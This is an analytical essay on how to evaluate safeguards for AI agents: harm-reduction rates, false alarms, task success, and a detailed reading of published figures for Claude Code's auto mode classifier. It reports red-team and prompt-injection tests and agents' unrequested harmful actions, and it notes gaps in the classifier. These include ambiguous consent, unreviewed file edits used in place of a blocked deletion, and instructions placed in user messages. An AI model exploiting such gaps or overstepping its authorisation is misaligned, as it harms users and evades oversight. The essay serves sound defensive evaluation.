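A reduction rate can account for severity by weighting each harm according to how bad it is. Tang and colleagues provide realistic proportions for each level of severity. In 90.50% of their 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history.

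Take two invented safeguards. Safeguard A prevents 80% of the episodes that cost only effort or trust, half of the easily reversed damage, and none of the rest. Safeguard B prevents 5%, 50% and 90% respectively. With a weight of 1 for lost effort or trust and 10 for easily reversed damage, the reductions are (own calculations):

| How the harms are counted | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
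| Every episode counts equally | 77% | 9% |
| Hard-to-reverse damage has a weight of 1,000 | 47% | 44% |
| Hard-to-reverse damage has a weight of 10,000 | 13% | 77% |

Safeguard B goes from nearly useless to clearly better because of 11 episodes. The weights are judgments, and people who stand to lose different things will choose different weights. The count of 11 is also uncertain, because the AI judge that assigned the severity labels matched the experts' agreed labels only 64% of the time, and the experts' initial labels matched each other 71% of the time. An evaluator who publishes a severity-weighted reduction should therefore also publish the unweighted counts for each severity level, so readers can apply their own weights.

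## Counting false alarms and lost task success

A safeguard that blocks every action reduces harm by 100%. In the invented email example, it would stop all 50 harmful actions and all 950 harmless ones, so the assistant couldn't answer any messages. Real safeguards are more selective, but most still block some legitimate work, and the reduction rate doesn't show how much.

### Measures that expose the cost

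The false-positive rate is the quickest check. It is 100% for the safeguard that blocks everything and 2% for the email safeguard. But it counts blocked actions, and the cost to the user depends on what the agent does next. After a wrongly blocked search, the agent may find another route in seconds or give up on the task. Evaluators can measure this in three ways:

- **Task success without an attack:** how often the agent finishes ordinary tasks. Any drop is a pure cost of the safeguard.
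- **Task success under attack:** how often the agent finishes the user's task when an attack is present. Attacks can derail an agent, so a good safeguard may raise this rate.
- **Safe and completed:** the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and does nothing harmful.

Suppose the 100 email runs ended as follows:

| | Safe, completed | Safe, not completed | Harmful, completed | Harmful, not completed |
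|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Email safeguard | 66 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Block everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The email safeguard lowers task success from 75% to 72%, but it raises the share of runs that were both safe and completed from 60% to 66%. Without the safeguard, the agent also took a harmful action in 15 of the 75 tasks it completed. For example, it sent a reply to the right person but also sent a tax return to a stranger.

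Papers often give the harm rate and task success separately, which is only enough to work out a range for the combined share:

lowest possible share = task success − harm rate (or zero, if that is negative)

highest possible share = task success or 100% − harm rate, whichever is smaller

For the email safeguard, the range is 64% to 72%.

### The choice of harmless cases

A false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless cases the evaluator tests. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether its next output will leak a secret. In most runs, a second agent pressed the first to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret. With the model Qwen3-32B, the detector flagged very different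 shares of other harmless calls:

| Harmless calls | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks for the secret | 5% |
| The agent is under pressure and never leaks | 5.5% |
| The agent shares the secret with permission, some time after reading it | 33% |
| The agent shares the secret with permission, just after reading it | 97–100% |

A developer could accurately report a 5% false-positive rate for a detector that would stop nearly every permitted disclosure of a secret the agent had just looked up. That rate is still useful because it predicts how often the detector would interrupt ordinary work. The last two rows show how the detector handles near-misses, which are harmless actions that closely resemble harmful ones.

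Some legitimate requests are hard to separate from attacks even in principle. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions in it, and the attacker's instruction is in that notice. AgentArmor, a safeguard by Wang and colleagues, has one setting that lets agents follow instructions found in files and another that forbids it. Forbidding it stops more attacks, but it also raises the false-positive rate and lowers task success, because many legitimate requests also require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

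Harmless steps after an injection are another difficult group. An assistant that reads a malicious email and ignores it still has other messages to answer, but a classifier may flag those replies because the malicious text is still in the context. Mou and colleagues found this in many classifiers when they tested them on recorded AgentDojo steps. Their accuracy and recall figures make it possible to work out the false-positive rates (own calculations):

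| Classifier | Harmful steps caught | Harmless steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o has perfect recall here, but it would interrupt most of the agent's legitimate work. Qwen3Guard has the lowest false-positive rate only because it flags almost nothing.

### A gate with no single false-positive rate

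Even with a fixed set of cases, people can disagree about which alarms are false. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) tests a gate that sorts each command into one of 33 classes, such as ordinary shell commands or access to credentials. The gate allows the command, holds it for a person to review or blocks it, depending on the class and on past approvals.

Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 skills from a public registry whose scanners had found nothing wrong with them. The gate held or blocked commands 170 times, an average of 3.2 times per skill. When a reviewer asked for the false-positive rate, they replied that it "does not exist as one number". They argue that the gate is meant to hold new kinds of commands, and that whether an interruption is a nuisance depends on what the operator would have allowed.

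An operator who wants to review everything would welcome all 170 interruptions. One who lets agents read files, write documentation, run tests and use ordinary shell commands unattended would want only 25 of them. The share of unwanted interruptions is therefore 0% for the first operator and 85% for the second. (This share is one minus precision, not a false-positive rate.)

The same disagreement affects their scan of 29,257 skills that the registry's scanners had all rated clean. The scan flagged 705 skills, mostly for instructions to download and run code from the internet. If only malicious skills count as correct detections, and the registry's ratings are right, all 705 are false alarms and the false-positive rate is 2.4%. But Taneja and Weber wanted to find actions that a strict security policy would forbid. By that standard, 92 of the 100 flagged skills they checked by hand were correct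 detections, which implies about 56 false alarms among the 705 and a false-positive rate of 0.2% (own calculations).

I think this shows that a false-positive rate can be calculated once a policy is stated. A developer could publish one rate for a strict policy and another for a lenient one. Some of the gate's errors, such as putting a command in the wrong class, don't depend on the policy. Taneja and Weber checked 50 randomly chosen holds and found that the gate had classified 49 of the commands correctly.

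### Stopping a run or sending feedback

When a safeguard detects an attack, it can end the run, as LlamaFirewall does, or send the agent feedback and let it continue, as TS-Flow does. Mou and colleagues tried both with TS-Guard as the classifier. These are the results for GPT-4o on Agent Security Bench, with the ranges calculated from the formulas above:

| Attack and response | Attack success | Task success | Safe and completed |
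|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no safeguard | 82.25% | 12.50% | 0–13% |
| Direct, stop the run | 5.50% | 2.75% | 0–3% |
| Direct, send feedback | 6.76% | 18.87% | 12–19% |
| Indirect, no safeguard | 80.00% | 48.00% | 0–20% |
| Indirect, stop the run | 5.50% | 46.63% | 41–47% |
| Indirect, send feedback | 6.19% | 49.01% | 43–49% |

Under direct injection, the agent completes hardly any tasks if the safeguard stops the run. If the safeguard gives the agent feedback instead, about one more attack in every 80 cases gets through, but the agent is nearly seven times as likely to finish the user's task.

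Under indirect injection, stopping the agent reduces task success much less, perhaps because the agent has often done part of the work before the attack arrives in a tool's output. The safeguards make the agent more useful even though task success is almost the same in all three rows. With either safeguard, at least 41% of runs were both safe and completed, compared with at most 20% without one.

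Across all six combinations of model and test, mean task success was 33% with no safeguard, 27% with stopping and 40% with feedback (own calculations). The gain from feedback is "approximately 10%" in the abstract, but 7 percentage points, a relative increase of 20%, when calculated from these means.

Task success alone can also be misleading. The sandwich defence had the highest task success of any method in the GPT-4o direct test, at 28%, but 66% of attacks still succeeded.

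Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, developed the feedback approach further in a system called TRIAD. Its classifier tells the agent to proceed, refuse or revise its plan. If the agent has to revise, it gets written advice on what to avoid, and the classifier then checks the new plan. Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on four models, with both direct and indirect injections from Agent Security Bench. They also tried it with the same classifier before they had trained it for this job (means are own calculations where the paper gives only separate results):

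| | Attack success | Task success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| TRIAD, untrained classifier | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| TRIAD, trained classifier | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The untrained classifier reduces attack success by 93% in relative terms, compared with 86% for the trained classifier, but it makes the agent refuse more than half the time. At most 26% of runs with the untrained classifier were both safe and completed, compared with at least 58% with the trained one.

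Sun and colleagues also reran Mou and colleagues' system, ToolSafe, on three of the four models. This time its feedback lowered task success, from 8% to 4% under direct injection and from 32% to 12% under indirect injection (own calculations). The two studies used different models, and Sun and colleagues allowed only five steps per run and gave no credit for partly finished tasks. They also describe ToolSafe's message as a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas Mou and colleagues' main results come from giving the agent the classifier's full analysis. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but the gain in task success seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

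### Losses hidden in an average

A small average cost can hide a large cost for some users. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a safeguard that checks every tool call against formal rules, such as a rule that a customer must confirm an exchange. If it denies a call, it tells the agent which rule the call broke and suggests what to do. They tested it with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks:

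| Tasks | No safeguard | With safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 66.0% | −7.9 points |
| Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% | +2.4 points |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 75.8% | +2.5 points |
| All | 72.7% | 70.9% | −1.8 points |

The overall 1.8-point drop in task success is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). But the agents completed about 45 fewer retail tasks out of 570, and gains of about 20 tasks in the other two areas partly offset that loss (own calculations). A retailer that read only the average would underestimate the drop in retail task success by a factor of four.

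The retail loss also appeared in a second experiment, in which one of the models ran each task four times. Retail success fell by 11.9 points and telecom success rose by 3.1, but airline success, which had risen in the first experiment, fell by 3.7. So the retail loss is probably real, but the earlier airline gain may have been chance. One of the retail rules is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which might explain part of the loss.

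Sankar and colleagues also tested agents on the DTap benchmark, where they let the agents read data but not change anything. In finance tasks, direct attack success fell from 36% to zero, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 87% to zero, so the restriction was very close to a safeguard that blocks everything. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely involve changing data, direct attack success fell from 55% to 2% and task success stayed at 75%. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their read-only set-up overstates the protection compared with one that permits legitimate changes.

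They also looked for the cause of each lost task. Of the 1,918 legitimate cases that agents solved only without the safeguard, 992 were medical cases in which the safeguard refused to register the patient, and 810 needed a change that it had no authority to approve. In just 13 cases, the safeguard never intervened, so those losses were due to chance. This kind of breakdown is useful because it shows which losses a developer could prevent by changing the rules.

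### When task success doesn't change

A safeguard can lower task success only by disrupting tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. If the agent completes few tasks without the safeguard, little or no drop in task success is weak evidence that the safeguard leaves useful work alone. For example, if an agent completes 10% of its tasks, even a safeguard that blocks everything lowers task success by only 10 percentage points.

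Verma and colleagues report that RAIL Guard has "zero impact on task completion", but they give two incompatible sets of completion rates. In the text, completion is 70.2% without a safeguard and 71.3% with the full safeguard. In a figure caption, it is 34% to 38% across all conditions. The lower figures might count every scenario and the higher ones only legitimate tasks, but Verma and colleagues don't explain the difference.

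The paper states that it used 1,600 runs per condition, which gives a 95% interval of a little over 3 percentage points in either direction for a change in the completion rate. A loss of 3 points would be about 4% of the agent's successful work if it normally completes 70% of tasks, and about 8% if it normally completes 36% (own calculations). The safeguard's false-positive rate was about 2%, so a large loss seems unlikely, but "no loss bigger than a few points" would be more accurate than "zero impact".

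### False alarms per run

A low false-positive rate per action can still disrupt many runs, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each action, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each try. Harmless runs in Raghav's test had a median of 23 calls to the model. At a false-positive rate of 5% per call, a run of that length has a 1 − 0.95^23, or 69%, chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. If every alarm stopped the agent, more than two-thirds of harmless runs of that length would not finish.

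The observed share was 59%, because false alarms tended to cluster in the same runs. For example, the email safeguard's 19 false alarms could be spread over 19 of the 100 runs, or they could all fall in two runs of ten actions each. The rate per action is 2% either way, but the share of runs affected is 19% in the first case and 2% in the second. Clustering is common because whatever confuses a safeguard once, such as an unusual file name or an injection in the context, is often still there for the next action. Differences in length between runs may also explain part of the gap between 69% and 59%.

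An evaluator should therefore measure the rate per run directly. The calculation is still useful for estimating how low the rate per action has to be. If false alarms are independent, keeping them to 5% of 23-action runs requires a rate of about 0.2% per action (own calculation).

Allowing fewer false alarms can mean missing many more leaks. At the original threshold, Raghav's detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. When Raghav raised the threshold so that only about one harmless run in twenty had an alarm, the detector caught the leak in 10 of 38 leaking runs. Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test runs, so this result may be slightly optimistic. A threshold chosen the same way on the training runs flagged 29% of harmless test runs instead of the intended 5%.

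How much an alarm disrupts work also depends on the response to it. Raghav suggests using a sensitive threshold to send calls for review and a much stricter one to halt the agent. But reviews take up people's time. Taneja and Weber estimate that an operator who tolerates a 5% failure rate would have to approve about 392 ordinary shell commands before there was enough evidence to let the agent run them unattended. Reaching that number would take about 143 skill installations at the rate seen in their experiment. Many people would presumably stop reading the requests long before then.

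### Comparing safeguards that trade harm against usefulness

The easiest comparison is between two safeguards where one is at least as good on both measures. Wang and colleagues compared AgentArmor with several others on AgentDojo:

| Safeguard | Attack success | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% |

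SecAlign beats AgentArmor on both measures, and it matches Progent on attack success while completing more tasks. But it requires retraining the model, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. CaMeL stops the 2% of attacks that SecAlign misses, but its task completion rate is 28 percentage points lower.

These rankings may not hold on other tests. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tasks, Progent lowered task success from 72.7% to 66.9%. A forbidden call took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. An operator with similar traffic would have lost task success without any measurable benefit.

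If a safeguard has an adjustable threshold, the evaluator can hold one measure roughly constant and compare the other. Raghav did this with the activation detector and an AI model that read the transcript. The detector caught 82% of leaking calls while flagging 5.5% of calls in harmless runs. The transcript reader caught only 26% of leaking calls at a threshold that flagged 4.8% of calls in harmless runs. This advantage came mostly from training, because a simple text classifier trained on the same examples ranked the calls almost as well as the detector.

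Sun and colleagues instead combine harm and usefulness in a single "helpfulness–safety" score for AgentHarm. If H is the harmful-task score and B is the score on legitimate tasks, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is their harmonic mean, with harm reversed:

score = 2 × B × (1 − H) ÷ (B + 1 − H)

With the harmonic mean, a safeguard that blocks everything scores zero, because B is zero. An ordinary average of B and 1 − H would give it 50%, so the harmonic mean is a sensible choice if the two measures have to be combined into one number.

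The objection to a single score is that very different agents can get the same one. These are two results for agents running Qwen3-32B, with the legitimate-task scores worked out from the formula (own calculations):

| Safeguard | Harmful-task score | Legitimate-task score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 86% | 36% |
| TRIAD with GPT-OSS Safeguard | 2% | 23% | 37% |

The first agent carries out most requests, including criminal ones. The second does almost no harm but fails at most of its tasks, so no company would treat the two as interchangeable.

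A single combined score also fixes how much usefulness is worth giving up for safety. With GPT-5.1, TRIAD's trained classifier lowered the harmful-task score from 22% to 14%, but the legitimate-task score fell from 82% to 74% (own calculations). The combined score fell from 80.3% to 79.7%. A bank might gladly accept that trade and someone who uses an agent to plan holidays might not, but the combined score is slightly lower for both.

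## A worked reading: the published figures for Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run commands without asking the user to approve each one. A classifier reviews the riskier actions instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Published figures for how much harm gets past auto mode range from 0% to 81%.

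### What the classifier reviews

File reads, searches and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information and decides whether to block it.

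Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent, or for text planted in a web page, to mislead the classifier. It also means the classifier often can't check facts such as who owns a file. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

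The March figures come from the article that describes this design. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test run in April. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added four sets of results in August, two of them from tests with the outside companies Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs.

| Test | Result | Share of what | Who decided what was harmful | Compared with |
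|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, ordinary work | 0.4% blocked | 10,000 tool calls | Not stated | Nothing |
| March, overeager actions | 17% missed | 52 actions | Employees or a later review | Nothing |
| March, data leaks | 5.7% missed | 1,000 generated attempts | Harmful by design | Nothing |
| April, ambiguous tasks | 81% missed | 142 unsafe actions | An AI judge | Nothing |
| August, paid testers | 89% blocked | 1,053 commands | The study's designers | Human review, 13.6% |
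| August, flagged sessions | 2.4% seriously harmful | Flagged auto mode sessions | An AI model | Manual approval, 6.3% |
| August, Apollo Research | 7% missed | Synthetic attacks, number not given | Harmful by design | Earlier version, 12% |
| August, Trajectory Labs | 0% succeeded | 720 attempts per model | Not stated | No classifier, 0.09% |

### March 2026: 0.4%, 17% and 5.7%

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses among 52 actions, all from real sessions at Anthropic, that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 30% (own calculation, Wilson method), so the true miss rate could be nearly twice the published one.

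The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the actions in the set and used them to decide what information to give the classifier, so the 17% miss rate may be somewhat too low. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, which doesn't match a whole number of actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The published rates may therefore be averages over several runs.

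The 5.7% miss rate comes from 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, such as sending credentials to an outside address. It is more precise than the other figure, with an interval of about 4% to 7% if the attempts are independent, but it measures something different. Pooling both sets would give a miss rate of 6.3%, which would reflect almost entirely the leak attempts (own calculations).

The 0.4% is the false-positive rate, or about 40 of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If it counted every block as an error, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. It also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If half of the calls were of those kinds, the rate among the calls the classifier reviewed would be 0.8%.

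This low rate is mostly due to the second stage. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the calls, or about 850, and the second released roughly 810 of them. But the second stage also let through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks than the first stage alone would have.

Nobody has published how common harmful actions are in Claude Code, so precision has to be calculated for assumed base rates. These are the results per 100,000 actions, using the 17% and the 0.4% (own calculations):

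| Assumed base rate | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The small sample of overeager actions adds little uncertainty to the precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is between 15% and 19% for any miss rate from 9% to 30%. With the first stage alone, precision would be about 1%.

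A wrong block usually only leads to a retry. But a session with 100 reviewed calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent (own calculation). At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of blocks doesn't measure how many were correct.

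None of the March figures measures harm reduction, because none has a baseline. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says its meaning depends on what the user did before auto mode. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

### April 2026: 81% missed

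Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. A typical one asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, where other people's jobs had similar names. The other kinds of task were deleting old code branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. For each request, fixed rules defined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

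The agent took 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The counts in the paper add up and match the published percentages. The 81% is the rate a user of the whole system would have experienced in these tasks, while the 70% is the rate for the classifier alone. The difference comes from 93 file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. This is a real gap in coverage, but its effect on the average depends on how often a missing command leads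 an agent to edit files.

One kind of task, deleting stored files, also accounted for most of the unsafe actions (84 of 142) and most of the misses (78 of 115). Without it, the miss rate would be 64% (own calculation).

Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed. Even if all 30 were safe actions that the judge had wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76% (own calculation).

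The gap between 17% and 81% is too large to be due to chance, since the intervals are 9% to 30% and 74% to 87%. Both figures can still be right because they come from different sets of actions. The 17% comes from 52 overeager actions that had already seemed wrong to somebody. The 81% comes from the April test, which deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, and the classifier had no tool results to help tell them apart. Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or it lacks context.

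The miss rate in ordinary use depends on how many harmful actions are of each kind. If a tenth of the harmful actions the classifier reviews resemble the April cases and the rest resemble the 52, it would miss about 22%. If half resemble the April cases, it would miss about 44% (own calculations). Ji and colleagues accept that the two rates aren't comparable, but they describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic. It comes from a small hand-picked set.

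They also ran the same requests with all permission checks turned off. The agent completed the task safely in 29.7% of cases without auto mode and 32.8% with it. With one run each, that gain of four tasks out of 128 (own calculation) could easily be chance.

The agent's own behaviour can change the denominator. Another outside comparison, *Ajar* (2026), could test auto mode only on calls that Claude Code proposed, so auto mode has fewer scored cases than the other defences. The researchers put the instruction prompting these calls in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the calls then looked like something the user wanted.

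### August 2026: 1,053 testers

For the largest comparison with human review, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task with manual approval. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

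| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. With the testers as the baseline, auto mode reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed from 910 to 116, a relative reduction of 87% and an absolute reduction of 75 percentage points (own calculations). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

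The precision of the 89% depends on how many different commands the vendor used, which Anthropic doesn't report. If each tester saw a different command, the interval is about 87% to 91%. If the vendor reused a few dozen commands, auto mode's result is based on far fewer independent cases, even though more than a thousand people took part.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Being watched may have made them more careful, but working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk may have made them less careful. They also became less attentive over time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The same study could therefore be used to claim that auto mode catches five times as many dangerous commands as the testers or 18 times as many, depending on which prompts are counted.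 The relative reduction in dangerous commands allowed is more stable, at 87% for the early prompts and 88% for the late ones (own calculations).

People can do much better in other settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 34 participants approve or deny each of 18 actions described in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, but the rate depended heavily on the action. They blocked an unrequested call to the airport 12% of the time and an unrequested public post about the user's travels 79% of the time (own calculations). The participants weren't programmers reviewing shell commands, so the 59.6% can't replace the 13.6%, but it suggests that the testers' result isn't a general measure of human review.

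That study also reports that participants allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Anthropic gives no such figure for its testers or for auto mode on the same task. Without harmless commands in the comparison, a reviewer who blocked everything would score 100% and beat both the testers and auto mode. The 0.4% from March makes it unlikely that auto mode blocked so indiscriminately, but that figure comes from an earlier version doing different work.

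### A test with harmless twins

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test from October, includes the missing harmless cases. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in four of the 102 dangerous tasks and the matching command in four of the 102 twins (own counts from the percentages), so it didn't distinguish between the two. This is expected because the classifier receives the command but not the code it runs. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval system, a relative reduction of 12% (own calculation). The two rates come from different agent programs, so the reduction isn't a clean measure of auto mode's effect.

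The researchers tested Anthropic's software with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, rather than the product as shipped. They designed the tasks to show the advantage of their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reviews its effects. The result is good evidence that reviewing commands by their text can miss harmful effects, but it doesn't measure how often real tools hide them.

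On SABER, a broader benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. This comparison involved the same substitutions and change of agent program. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% instead of 57.4%.

### Flagged sessions

The tester study used planted commands, but Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts that allow such analysis, that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a company's service depends on.

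The relative difference is 62% (own calculation), but the denominator is flagged sessions, not all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined or how often the pipeline flagged each mode. In this invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flags every seriously harmful one:

| | Flagged | Seriously harmful | Share of flagged sessions | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
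| Manual approval | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | |
| Auto mode, flagged equally often | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 62% |
| Auto mode, flagged more often | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Auto mode, flagged less often | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 81% |

All three auto mode rows fit the published percentage. The pipeline might flag auto mode more often if, for instance, long unattended sessions caused more false alarms. Anthropic also reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but unequal flagging could produce that pattern too.

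Users also chose their own mode. Suppose the mode has no effect, and serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions involved production systems, the rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4% (own calculations). Some difference of this kind is likely, because Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people leave auto mode working for hours, so each session may contain more chances for something to go wrong.

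It is unclear how much human review the manual sessions had. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so some of its benefit may come from reviewing commands that nobody reviewed before. That would help users, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges commands better than an attentive person does.

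The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic assigned users to a mode at random and graded a random sample of sessions from each group.

### The Apollo Research retest

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks the classifier would miss. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a reduction of five percentage points, or 42% (own calculation).

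The baseline here is the earlier classifier. The 42% therefore measures an improvement to auto mode and not how much harm auto mode prevents.

The 12% and 7% miss rates also combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo withheld. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of what the old one missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these attacks, then in every 100 the new one would catch six that the old one missed and miss nearly two that it caught, so its miss rate would be about 8% (own calculation). The results on unseen attacks are decent evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

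But Apollo seems to have used the same unseen attacks before and after, so the test used fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. There is also no false-positive rate for the new version, so readers can't tell whether it catches more attacks partly because it blocks more actions of every kind.

Anthropic warns against using the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find failures and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but describes problems that anyone labelling such cases would face. For example, they would have to decide what counts as a user authorising an action during a task that lasts for days, and whether a monitor should step in when the agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it.

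### Trajectory Labs: none of 720

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, running each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If all 720 attempts are independent, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the true success rate for one model. If the ten runs of each scenario always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 observations and the limit is 4.2% (own calculations). The right limit lies between these two figures and applies only to attacks like these.

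The zero attack success rate with auto mode is hard to interpret because the rate without its protection was already low. Anthropic reports an average of 0.09% for its latest models. If those are the same three models, with 720 attempts each, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts (own inference). Auto mode would then have reduced attack success by 100% by preventing two attacks. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 0.5 for this difference, far below the significance threshold of 3.84. These results are good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence that the classifier adds to their resistance.

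By contrast, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. The review therefore cut the number of successful attacks by 95 in 720 runs, a relative reduction of 69% (own calculations). Anyone who compared only auto mode's 0% with Codex's 5.83% would credit auto mode with a difference that comes almost entirely from the models. The two products also ran at different reasoning settings, and OpenAI released a new version of its review system shortly before the results came out.

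These were transferred attacks, which Trajectory Labs had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The news site The Decoder reports that, on another set, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. That rate is closer to 0.09% than it may look, because an attack with a 0.09% chance per attempt would succeed about 1.3% of the time in 15 independent attempts (own calculation).

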